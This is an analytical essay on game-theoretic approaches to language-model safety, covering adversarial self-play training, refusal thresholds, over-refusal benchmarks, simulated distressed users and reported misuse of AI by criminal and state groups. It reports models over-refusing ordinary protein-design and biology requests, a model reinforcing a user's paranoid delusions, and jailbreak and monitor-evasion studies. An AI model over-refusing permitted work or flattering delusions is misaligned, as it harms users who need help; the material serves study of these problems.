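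Because so much changed at once, we can't tell from these results whether the payoffs made the difference. The researchers also removed or replaced some parts of AdvGame separately, and those experiments suggest that the payoffs were not the main cause. The next table gives attack success rates for the Qwen model. Every version of AdvGame in it has separate models and a general-sum game.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Do Anything Now |
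|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| AdvGame, attacker learns only the output format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| AdvGame, judge scores each reply separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| AdvGame, no moving average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |
| AdvGame, learning from scores (GRPO) | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |

Without the moving average, AdvGame does worse than Self-RedTeam on two of the three tests. AdvGame still keeps most of its lead when the attacker is trained only to write in the right format. In that version, the attacker gets no reward for a successful attack, so the swapped rewards can't influence it.

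The version that learns from scores is the closest to Self-RedTeam, and its lead is small on two of the tests. None of the experiments negates the reward of AdvGame's attacker while keeping everything else the same, so we don't know whether such an attacker would learn to provoke gibberish.

### Two models on the same side

In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) train two defending models with compatible goals instead of training an attacker. In their method, WaltzRL, a conversation agent answers the user and a feedback agent checks the answer. If the feedback agent judges the answer unsafe or needlessly cautious, it suggests improvements, and the conversation agent writes a new answer. Both agents stay in use after training, so an attacker has to get past both.

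The conversation agent earns 1 point for an answer that is safe and not an over-refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent's main reward is the improvement in that score. Suppose someone asks how to steal a person's heart and the conversation agent refuses, which earns 0. If the feedback leads it to give romantic advice, the new answer earns 1, and so does the feedback agent. This reward counts only if the feedback agent judged the first answer correctly, so it gains nothing by changing a good answer.

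Zhang and colleagues call this a positive-sum game. The two agents' interests differ slightly, since the feedback agent can earn its improvement reward only when the first answer is bad. But it cannot make the first answer worse, so the difference does no harm within a conversation.

They trained both agents from Llama 3.1 8B, first the feedback agent alone and then both together. The table shows percentages averaged over three sets of attacks and two sets of benign prompts.

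| System | Attacks that succeed | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5 | 25.7 |
| Original model with a safety filter | 9.0 | 29.8 |
| Conversation agent trained alone | 12.2 | 8.6 |
| Conversation agent trained alone, with a safety filter | 5.3 | 14.9 |
| WaltzRL | 3.7 | 7.6 |

A filter that replaces unsafe answers with refusals stops attacks but also refuses more harmless requests. WaltzRL reduces both successful attacks and refusals of harmless requests, although training the conversation agent alone produces most of the drop in refusals.

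The content of the feedback matters too. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a stock sentence based on the correct labels, the system still refused 16.6 percent of the benign prompts. They suggest that a model that has refused a risky-looking request needs a reason to reverse the refusal. The trained feedback agent intervened on only 6.7 percent of ordinary prompts.

These results show that a defender can improve without a zero-sum game. They aren't evidence of whether attackers share any interests with the provider, because the attackers are not players in this game. Their prompts come from a fixed dataset and don't change as the defender learns. Zhang and colleagues also don't compare WaltzRL with Self-RedTeam. Their figures aren't comparable with those in the AdvGame paper, because attacks from WildJailbreak succeed against the original Llama model 39.0 percent of the time in their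 tests and 58.6 percent in AdvGame's.

### A fraudster and a saboteur

Outside training, attackers have their own aims. Most fraudsters want money and don't care whether the provider loses anything, but a saboteur with a grudge against the provider wants to hurt it. Both ask a model for a scam letter, and each would do 10 units of harm with it. The fraudster would make 4 units of profit, whereas the saboteur values the harm itself at 10.

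The provider now adds a safeguard. Attempts to get a scam letter succeed only half the time, and the model offers to help write an honest sales letter instead. An honest letter would earn the fraudster 3 and the provider 1. Each fraudster has time for only one of the two letters.

| | Scam letter, no safeguard | Attempt at a scam letter, with safeguard | Honest letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster's payoff | 4 | 2 | 3 |
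| Saboteur's payoff | 10 | 5 | −1 |
| Provider's payoff | −10 | −5 | 1 |

Before the safeguard, the fraudster and the saboteur both choose the scam letter. Afterwards, the fraudster does better with the honest letter, so the provider gains 1 instead of losing 10. The saboteur keeps trying for the scam letter, and the provider loses 5 on average.

The saboteur's payoffs are the exact negatives of the provider's. A provider that used the zero-sum model for everyone would predict the saboteur's behaviour correctly but get the fraudster's wrong. It would also think it had no reason to offer the honest letter, because an attacker with exactly opposed interests would never accept anything that benefits the provider.

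The numbers are invented, and plenty of fraudsters have no honest alternative that pays nearly as well. If the honest letter earned this fraudster only 1, he too would keep trying for the scam letter, and the provider would again lose 5 on average. To predict a safeguard's effect, the provider has to know what attackers want and what else they could do, as well as how much harm they cause.

### Schelling's burglar

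The economist Thomas Schelling made mixed-motive games central to the study of conflict in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He placed them between zero-sum conflict and pure coordination, in which both sides want the same outcome and only have to work out how to reach it, like two people trying to find each other in a department store. Schelling thought that most real conflicts, including strikes and wars, are mixed-motive games.

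One of his examples is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar may be happy to leave quietly, and the householder may be happy to let him. But either may shoot first because he fears the other is about to. They are in conflict over the silver, but neither wants anyone to get shot.

The householder and the burglar both gain if the householder can convince the burglar that he is free to go. In a zero-sum game, the householder could never gain by telling the burglar something that helped him. Treating the burglar as a pure enemy could cause the outcome that both most want to avoid.

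A model and its users can also have interests that are only partly opposed. An employee might paste customers' records into a chatbot, against company rules, to finish a report on time. She would probably be just as happy with a method that removed the customers' names first, but if the model simply refuses, she may look for a way around the refusal. Similarly, a curious tester who tries to trick a model into giving him a forbidden recipe may only want to find out whether the trick works. If he reports the weakness to the provider, they both benefit.

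The conflict is sharper when someone who is thinking about suicide asks for information that could help them die. The user wants the information, and the provider wants to withhold it. But the user may also want relief or someone to talk to, and the provider wants them to find both. A refusal alone withholds the information without helping the user find either.

### Users in distress

Such conversations are a small share of a very large total. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of three problems in a given week.

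| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The user figure for suicide covers only explicit signs, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Some people appear in more than one row. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the rates had stayed the same, about 1.35 million people a week would have shown explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 630,000 would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania.

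These estimates are rough, and OpenAI warns that they may change significantly as its methods improve and that detecting rare conversations means accepting some false alarms. Experts also disagree about what a good reply is. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI, they agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

OpenAI rarely wants the model to simply refuse in these conversations. In one of its examples, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model takes the fear seriously, says that no aircraft can do this, suggests a way to calm down, and encourages the user to talk to someone they trust. If the user's and provider's interests were exactly opposed, they would have no use for such a conversation.

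The worst failures can also look different from a successful attack. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes a lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself, and a Wall Street Journal report about a man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions. In the second case, the reported failure was that the model agreed with him, and training it to spot people who are trying to trick it would not obviously have helped.

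OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explained that the company might tell the police about an imminent threat to someone else, but that it was not reporting self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. There is also a strategic reason not to report self-harm, because a person who expects a visit from the police may stop talking about suicide, and the model then loses its chance to help.

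The provider may also have interests that users don't share. OpenAI trains its models to encourage people who are very attached to ChatGPT to spend time with other people. But a company that earns money when people use its product may also profit from that attachment.

### Simulated users who push back

OpenAI now tests how its models handle distress by having them talk to simulated users. Its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026) introduced these tests, and *GPT-5.6* (2026), its report on that August's ChatGPT update, gives newer results. The simulated users are "realistic, yet adversarial", and they respond to what the model writes. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's safety policies.

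| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.4% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.7% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 81.6% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

On self-harm, the share of messages that broke the rules rose from 3.3 percent in June to 9.9 percent in August. OpenAI calls this a statistically significant regression, but it saw no increase in bad replies when it tested the new model with real users. In March, it had also reported worse results on self-harm tests that did not show up among real users.

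One explanation is that the simulated users push harder than real people do. OpenAI built the tests around cases its models were already handling badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

Alternatively, the trials with real users may have been too small to detect the problem. Suppose one reply in 100,000 breaks the rules and a new model triples that rate. A trial with 100,000 replies from each model would find about one bad reply from the old model and three from the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) acknowledges that such trials have wide error bars for this reason.

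Unlike a single prompt, a simulated conversation can show whether a model recovers from a small early mistake after the simulated user builds on it, but it can't show whether a real person would have felt better. Someone in distress may calm down after a kind reply, or agree to call a friend, but a simulated user designed to provoke bad replies is unlikely to do either. Similarly, a model that repeated a crisis line's number in every message might score well because it broke no rules, yet be little help.

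Another OpenAI method takes real past chats, removes the model's last reply, and has a new model write a replacement. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues developed it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* because most safety tests give little information about how often a model will fail in actual use. The method correctly predicted whether errors would become more or less common in 92 percent of cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

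OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the method predicted a fall in unacceptable replies about mental health from 0.03 to 0.02 percent for the version of GPT-5.6 Sol released in July. The August tests used a different version, so the two results don't contradict each other. The method replaces only the last reply, so it can't show how the user would have responded or where the conversation would have gone next.

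### Can a hostile test help a friendly user?

Carlini and colleagues defend using unrealistic attackers as test cases, and their reasoning applies here too, because a weakness exists no matter who finds it. If a hostile simulated user can get a model to endorse a delusion after forty messages, a sincere user with the same delusion might get the same response.

OpenAI's figures from October 2025 give this argument some support. The company tested an updated GPT-5 on difficult conversations, chosen because they were likely to produce bad replies. It also estimated how much the rate of bad replies fell in real use, partly because of other safeguards. The first column below is calculated from the test scores.

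| Area | Fall in bad replies, difficult tests | Estimated fall in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related conditions | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | about 80% |

The improvements in the hard cases came with large improvements for ordinary users. When the differences between models are smaller, tests on hard cases and results from ordinary use can rank the models differently. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the difficult conversations about emotional reliance, scoring 78.5 percent compared with 81.2. It did better in early trials with real users, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in that result.

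Adversarial tests seem to be good at finding weaknesses, but less reliable for deciding which of two fairly safe models will serve distressed users better. Making that comparison would require simulated users that have their own aims and can achieve them. For example, a simulated user might play a lonely person who ends the conversation after deciding to phone a sister. The tester could count how often that happens, as well as how often the model breaks a rule.

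## Requests that serve both harmless and harmful ends

A model that serves users with different aims needs some idea of what each user wants, but the text of a request may not reveal it. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The request is dual-use because its text doesn't show whether the user is planning a Fourth of July show, working on a school project or building explosives.

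A careful enough reader could find the malicious aim in a disguised harmful request, like those that Self-RedTeam's attacker writes, because the aim stays in the text. Careful reading doesn't help with the firework question, because the school pupil and the bomb-maker may type the same words.

A model that guesses at intent may react to small differences in wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a test of OpenAI's o3, which was trained either to comply fully or to refuse. The model fully answered a request for technical details of igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, but refused a slightly more suspicious-sounding request for the same information.

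### The refusal threshold

A provider that can't tell harmless askers from harmful ones has to treat them all alike. Let p be the base rate, the share of askers who intend harm. Let B be the benefit a harmless asker gets from an answer, and H the harm a harmful asker does with one, in the same units. A refusal has a value of 0.

Answering is then worth (1 − p)B − pH per asker on average. The provider should answer when (1 − p)B is greater than pH, which is the same as

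p < B/(B + H).

Suppose B is 1 and H is 1,000. The threshold is then 1/1,001, so the provider should answer if fewer than about one asker in a thousand intends harm.

| Harmful askers | Average benefit of answering | Average harm of answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.1 | Answer |
| 1 in 500 | 0.998 | 2 | Refuse |

In the second row, refusing is right even though 499 of every 500 people refused are harmless. In a game where every request comes from an attacker, p is 1, and the provider should refuse whenever an answer would do any harm.

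The base rate may also depend on the provider's policy. Suppose 100,000 people a month send a certain question and 10 of them intend harm. The provider answers it but refuses a more suspicious-sounding version, so 100 more people with harmful aims switch to the accepted wording. The base rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 910, which is above the threshold. The provider therefore needs to estimate who will ask once people know it answers.

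### Only added harm counts

H should include only the harm that the answer adds to the harm the asker could do without it. If a criminal can find the same information in a library, a refusal prevents very little harm.

For example, suppose an attack would do 100,000 units of damage, and the asker would succeed 5 percent of the time without the model's answer and 6 percent of the time with it. The answer adds one percentage point, so H is 1,000. A provider that counted the whole 6 percent would set H at 6,000 and refuse the question even if only one asker in 3,000 intended the attack. Answering would bring an average benefit of almost 1 per asker and add an average harm of about 0.33. B should likewise count only what the answer adds, since a student who can look it up elsewhere loses little from a refusal.

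Yuan and colleagues describe an older OpenAI policy on illicit behaviour, under which the model refused anything that too closely resembled a request for advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The newer test is whether a reply would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". For instance, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not targeted help with stealing a car.

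A criminal can also turn to another AI model. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, sent 19 models 15 requests for usable help with something biologically harmful, five times each. Seven models refused every time. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once in 75 attempts. The researchers counted refusals but did not test whether the answers would have worked, so it is unclear how much a criminal would gain by switching models.

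If each provider argues that its own refusal is pointless because the others will answer, they may all answer, even though they could have prevented the harm by all refusing. One provider's answer can add almost no harm even when all the providers' answers together add a lot.

### What a half-harmful training mix teaches

Developers can accidentally set the wrong threshold through the training data. Half of Self-RedTeam's seed prompts are harmful, probably a far higher share than among real users. Suppose an ambiguous text in training comes from a harmful seed half the time and a harmless one otherwise, and the reward depends on the seed. The defender is then wrong half the time whether it answers or refuses. It will learn to refuse if the reward penalizes a harmful answer more than a needless refusal, and to answer if the reward penalizes a harmful answer less.

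If answering a harmless asker does 1 unit of good (B) and answering a harmful one does 1,000 units of harm (H), the right training penalties depend on how many real askers are harmful. When 1 in 10,000 is harmful, refusing everyone loses about 1 unit per asker and answering everyone loses 0.1. If half the askers in the training mix are harmful, the penalty for a needless refusal must therefore be ten times the penalty for a harmful answer. When 1 in 500 is harmful, answering everyone loses 2 units per asker, so the penalty for a harmful answer must be twice the penalty for a needless refusal. A developer who uses the same penalties for both kinds of request will train the wrong behaviour on one of them.

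A judge that labels the text itself, such as WildGuard, doesn't solve the problem, because its label doesn't depend on the base rate.

### The ambiguous-request theorem

*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what any defender can do if it sees only the current request. The paper's game is a conversation with a fixed number of turns, in which only the user knows whether their aim is harmless or malicious.

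A request is called ambiguous if it looks innocent by itself and can come up in two different conversations, one harmless and one malicious. Any real answer brings the user some benefit in the harmless conversation but leads to harm in the malicious one. A refusal prevents that harm but brings the harmless user no benefit. If such a request exists, a defender that sees only the current request cannot have both zero failures and positive helpfulness in the harmless conversation.

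The proof is short:

1. Let r be the probability that the defender answers the ambiguous request. It sees the same text in both conversations, so r is the same in both.
2. A malicious user chooses their own messages and can always bring about the malicious conversation. The probability of failure is therefore at least r.
3. Zero failures requires r to be 0.
4. The defender then always refuses the harmless user as well, and its helpfulness in that conversation is 0.

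A defender with zero failures may still be helpful in conversations without ambiguous requests. But it is useless to everyone if every useful conversation contains an ambiguous request that the user needs answered.

The base rate of malicious users doesn't appear in the theorem. The theorem requires zero failures, so one malicious user in a billion rules out an answer just as one in two does. This is equivalent to making H infinite, which lowers the refusal threshold to 0. A provider that tolerates rare failures can still answer when the base rate is 1 in 10,000. The theorem proves that safety and helpfulness conflict on ambiguous requests, but it doesn't determine how much of one to give up for the other.

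### What memory can and cannot do

Seeing the last few messages as well doesn't remove the conflict in general, because the message that separates the two conversations may lie further back. La Malfa and colleagues therefore propose a running record, which they call a watchman. The system updates the record with every message, and the defender refuses when it marks the current point as risky. They prove that such a defender can have zero failures and still be helpful under these conditions:

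- Refusing throughout a conversation never causes harm.
- The record never confuses a point where an answer could lead to harm with one where it could not.
- Whenever a harmless user needs an answer, giving one is safe.
- Where the record can't tell harmless users apart, a single answer helps all of them.

The requirement that every needed answer be safe excludes the hardest dual-use requests. Memory helps only if the nurse and the poisoner from the earlier example have said different things. If their conversations are word-for-word the same, the proof of the theorem still applies, with the whole conversation in place of the single request.

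If m earlier pieces of information matter, a perfect record may have to distinguish 2^m situations, although storing which one applies takes only m bits. For an imperfect record, the probability of failure is at most the number of turns times the rate at which the record misses a risky point. With 20 turns and a miss rate of 0.1 percent, that is at most 2 percent. This miss rate is for the worst possible point in any conversation. A low average rate is not enough, since La Malfa and colleagues construct a monitor whose average error can be made arbitrarily small but which fails every time against a user who targets its blind spot.

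A provider that tolerates some failures can benefit from much cruder information. Suppose 500,000 people send a question, 1 in 500 of them intends harm, and B and H are still 1 and 1,000. Suppose also that a warning sign appears earlier in the conversation for 90 percent of the people who intend harm and 5 percent of those who don't.

| Policy | Harmless askers answered | Harmful askers answered | Total benefit minus harm |
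|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 499,000 | 1,000 | −501,000 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse those with the warning sign | 474,050 | 100 | +374,050 |

Only about one in 4,700 people without the warning sign intends harm, so answering them is worthwhile. An identity check could sort askers in the same way. The warning sign becomes less useful if harmful askers learn to avoid it.

### Maximising helpfulness subject to zero failure

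Always refusing is an equilibrium of a game that scores only safety, so La Malfa and colleagues propose a different goal. Among the defenders that never fail, whatever a malicious user does, the best is the one that gives the most expected help to the harmless user it serves worst. They prove that the defender with the perfect record achieves this goal under two further assumptions. The first is that helpfulness adds up turn by turn. The second is that wherever a harmless user meets a refusal, a malicious user could reach the same point and turn any answer into harm.

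This goal rules out blanket refusal only if every harmless user can safely get some help. If the nurse can't, every defender with zero failures scores 0, because she is the worst-served user. A defender that refuses only her therefore scores the same as one that refuses everyone. Averaging over harmless users would give the two different scores. La Malfa and colleagues mention a version of their game in which each aim has a fixed probability, and that version could also account for the base rate.

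Their experiments show how training against attacks can make a model refuse harmless requests more often. The researchers trained attackers and defenders through self-play over several turns, using 815 malicious and 900 benign prompts. The table gives percentages before and after training for two of the models, Qwen3.6 35B and Gemma 4 26B. The first row is for prompts they held back from their own training set.

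| Test | Qwen: attacks that succeed | Qwen: benign prompts refused | Gemma: attacks that succeed | Gemma: benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts | 17.0 → 7.7 | 0.0 → 0.3 | 63.0 → 48.5 | 0.0 → 5.8 |
| AdvBench | 22.4 → 7.1 | 1.9 → 7.6 | 69.9 → 52.5 | 0.0 → 5.5 |
| WildJailbreak | 15.4 → 7.3 | 1.4 → 6.7 | 42.1 → 36.2 | 0.1 → 10.6 |

Gemma's 10.6 percent is an average over three saved versions of the defender, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

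Whether these trades are worth making depends on what share of askers intend harm. On WildJailbreak, training prevented harmful answers to 8.1 percent of attacks on Qwen but made it refuse an additional 5.3 percent of benign prompts. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, the trade is worthwhile only when more than about one asker in 1,530 intends harm. For Gemma, the threshold is about one in 560. Both defenders would therefore improve a service where one asker in 500 intends harm, but worsen one where only one in 10,000 does.

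### Answers between yes and no

A model can also give part of an answer. Suppose a full answer has B = 1 and H = 1,000 as before, while a general overview gives a harmless asker 0.6 and adds harm of 20 when the asker intends harm. The full answer is now best when fewer than about one asker in 2,450 intends harm, the overview is best from there up to about one in 34, and refusal is best above that. At 1 in 500, where the provider previously had to refuse, the overview is worth about 0.56 per asker. Between 1 in 2,450 and 1 in 1,001, the overview replaces a full answer, which makes the provider more cautious than before.

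OpenAI adopted this approach, which it calls safe completion, with GPT-5 in August 2025. In the first stage of training, the model learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the second stage, reinforcement learning gives each reply a reward equal to its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, both between 0 and 1. A detailed but clearly dangerous reply might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.1, while a safe, moderately helpful overview might get 0.6.

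On the question about igniting a pyrotechnic material, GPT-5 withheld the figures, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for buying equipment. A licensed professional would find this useful, but less so than o3's answer. The reward depends on what the reply contains and not on the share of askers who intend harm, so policy writers have to build any estimate of that share into the line between safe and unsafe content.

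Yuan and colleagues compared a safe-completion model with a refusal-trained model that differed only in this part of its safety training. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. The reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent. GPT-5 also did better than o3 on safety and helpfulness, although those models differ in many other ways.

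A reply can be unsafe even when it stays general. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on harmless, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks, and a judge model rated the replies. For dual-use requests, the judge rated 58 percent of replies unsafe when the model stayed on the risky topic but kept to a high level, compared with 19 percent when the model first turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help with that task.

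Direct answers to the original request were unsafe 52 percent of the time, slightly less often than high-level answers. Removing detail is unlikely to make an answer more dangerous, so models probably keep to a high level when a request already looks risky. This may also explain some of the gap between high-level answers and safer tasks, so the comparison doesn't prove that changing the task causes the improvement.

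Small changes in wording still greatly affect whether models reply safely, as they did with o3. Uppaal and colleagues sent each model five wordings of every dual-use request. On average, all five replies were safe for only 53 percent of the requests, and for 25 percent, some were safe and others weren't. GPT-5.4 often gave unsafe detail even though, when asked separately how to handle the same request, it chose a restricted answer or a refusal.

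Anthropic uses a different kind of graded answer. When a filter on Claude Fable 5 (released in June 2026) flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 replies instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that this is a far better experience than an outright refusal and that more than 95 percent of sessions involve no such switch. If the weaker model's answer adds less harm, the switch works like the overview in the example. It most disadvantages people whose harmless questions need the stronger model.

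### How often models refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal varies widely by subject. In its report on Fable 5, Anthropic found very low rates on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias, but the testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, saw a switch to Opus 4.8 on about 8 percent of its tasks, mostly science questions.

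The main part of RefusalBench, from May 2026, measures how often models refuse protein design requests. Weidener and colleagues, at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, wrote 47 sets of three prompts. Each set applies the same task to three proteins: an ordinary human one, an intermediate case, and one linked to a toxin or a dangerous pathogen. The table gives some of the models' refusal rates at the two extremes.

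| Model | Ordinary human protein | Toxin or dangerous pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |

Opus 4.6 already refused every prompt in the riskiest group, so the extra refusals in Opus 4.7 were all for safer prompts and didn't improve detection. Grok 4.20 best separated the riskiest prompts from the safer ones. But even the riskiest prompts describe legitimate research, and the test doesn't include a base rate, so it can't show how many of them a model should refuse.

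These figures describe the whole service, not just the model. Almost all of the Claude refusals gave the same reason, which the researchers take as a sign of a fixed filter. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports filter blocks and model refusals separately for OR-Bench-Hard, a test of over-refusal. A filter blocked 17.4 percent of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2 percent. In its July report, Anthropic described Opus 5's over-refusal on benign requests as among the lowest of any recent model. Both findings can be true if Anthropic used easier prompts or left out the filter.

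Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. A common shortcut is to look for standard refusal phrases at the start of a reply. On a larger set of prompts in the same paper, GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8 percent by this shortcut but 20.9 percent according to judges who considered the whole reply, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers. For Opus 5, the rate was 7.0 percent by the shortcut and 11.5 percent according to the judges.

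Anthropic has since loosened its filters. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that biology questions triggered about 85 percent fewer switches to the weaker model in the company's own tests. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60 percent fewer interventions on cybersecurity. One company founder told Axios that his users had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

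### When the harm would be catastrophic

This arithmetic arguably doesn't matter for something like a biological weapon. If the harm H is a billion times the benefit B, the provider should refuse unless fewer than about one asker in a billion intends harm. No provider could establish that, because even if it vetted three billion askers and found them all harmless, it could be only 95 percent confident that the rate was that low.

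The objection is right about any request whose answer would add that much harm, and the provider should refuse it without trying to estimate the base rate. But H is the average harm that one answer adds, which can be tiny even when the catastrophe would be enormous. Suppose the catastrophe would do 100 billion units of harm, and B is still 1.

| How much the answer raises a harmful asker's chance of success | H | Answer if the share of harmful askers is below |
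|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 billion | about 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 1,000 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.1 | 10 in 11 |

A missing step in a weapon procedure might belong in the top row, and an explanation of a routine blood test in the bottom row. In the middle row, the decision depends on the base rate, even though the catastrophe is the same.

But nobody can measure a change of one in 100 million. Uncertainty also raises H. If there is one chance in a thousand that a middling question belongs in the top row, its H is at least a million. That is a good reason to refuse questions close to the most dangerous topics, but a poor reason to refuse biology questions in general. Anthropic's August update was meant to help with questions such as how to interpret lab results or understand symptoms. The fall in false alarms suggests that a filter can separate many of these questions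 from dangerous requests, though we can't tell from it whether the new filter misses more of the dangerous ones.

Large stakes can also increase the benefit of answering, because some people who ask about a pathogen are working on vaccines or detection. If an answer helps one defender prevent a catastrophe as much as it helps one attacker cause it, then whether to answer depends on whether more defenders than attackers are asking, not on the size of the catastrophe. Defenders very probably outnumber attackers among people who ask a general question about how a disease spreads. But a production method may help an attacker far more than a defender, which would again be a reason to refuse.

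Graded answers can also help here, but they do not remove the risk. Yuan and colleagues tested 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of them harmless. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model was as safe as the refusal-trained one and about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale. Of the replies that graders judged unsafe, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's and 42.7 percent of o3's carried a moderate or high risk of harm.

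## Many attackers with different aims and skills

A base rate counts everyone who intends harm alike, whatever type of attacker they are. A bored teenager and a foreign intelligence service might both be among the 1 in 500 who send a question for a bad reason. The teenager may give up after one refusal, and would probably do little damage even with an answer. The intelligence service can keep trying for months and knows how to use the answer.

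The provider usually can't tell which type of attacker it faces. A game has incomplete information if at least one player doesn't know something important about another, such as their aims or abilities. In the 1960s, the economist John Harsanyi showed how to analyse such games by supposing that chance picks each player's type from a known distribution before play begins. A defender who knows the distribution, but not a particular attacker's type, can then choose the strategy that does best on average. Bayesian Stackelberg games apply this idea to security.

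A provider wants the defence that leaves the least total harm. If a type has n attackers, each of whom would do h units of harm if nothing stopped them, and a defence stops a share s of that harm, then the type still does n × h × (1 − s) units of harm. The total is the sum of this amount over all types of attacker.

### Two defences and three types

Suppose a provider faces 900 novices, 99 criminals and one state group (the figures are invented), and can afford only one of two defences. Defence X might be a filter that recognises plainly harmful requests and well-known tricks. Defence Y might be a team of investigators who look for suspicious patterns across many conversations.

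| Type | Number | Harm each | X stops | Harm left under X | Y stops | Harm left under Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 900 | 1 | 95% | 45 | 60% | 360 |
| Criminals | 99 | 20 | 50% | 990 | 55% | 891 |
| State group | 1 | 500 | 0% | 500 | 20% | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | 1,535 | | 1,651 |

X is the better choice. But a provider whose model contains only the strongest attacker would compare 500 with 400 and pick Y, which leaves 116 more units of harm. The mistake comes from leaving out the 900 novices, and the provider would make it even if every attacker gained exactly what the provider lost.

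Y becomes the better defence if the state group is dangerous enough. If the group would do 5,000 units of harm instead of 500, X leaves 6,035 units and Y leaves 5,251. The two defences leave equal harm when the state group would do 1,080 units. Above that, considering only the strongest attacker gives the right answer, because that attacker matters more to the choice between X and Y than the other 999 combined.

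The provider therefore needs to know roughly how many attackers of each type there are and how much harm they would do. Most of the public evidence comes from AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned.

### Who the companies have caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind five of them had very little in common.

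| Who | Aim | What they did with Claude's help |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, linked to the group Midnight Blizzard | Military and diplomatic secrets, mainly Ukrainian | Had AI agents rewrite their malware whenever a security product detected it |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Espionage | Searched network equipment for unknown flaws, with more than a dozen possible finds in one month |
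| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Extortion | Searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys, and stole customer data from software companies |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | Exposing people linked to a political movement | Got into at least 14 of 42 targets and built a search engine for the stolen records |
| A French advertising agency | Payment from clients | Filled about 70 fake news sites with articles in about 20 languages |

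OpenAI's reports describe more fraud and propaganda. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) lists banned OpenAI accounts that were used for romance scams, for impersonating law firms and US officials, and for a smear campaign against Japan's first woman prime minister, as well as accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers a Russian and an Iranian operation that spread political messages through false-front journalists and a think tank.

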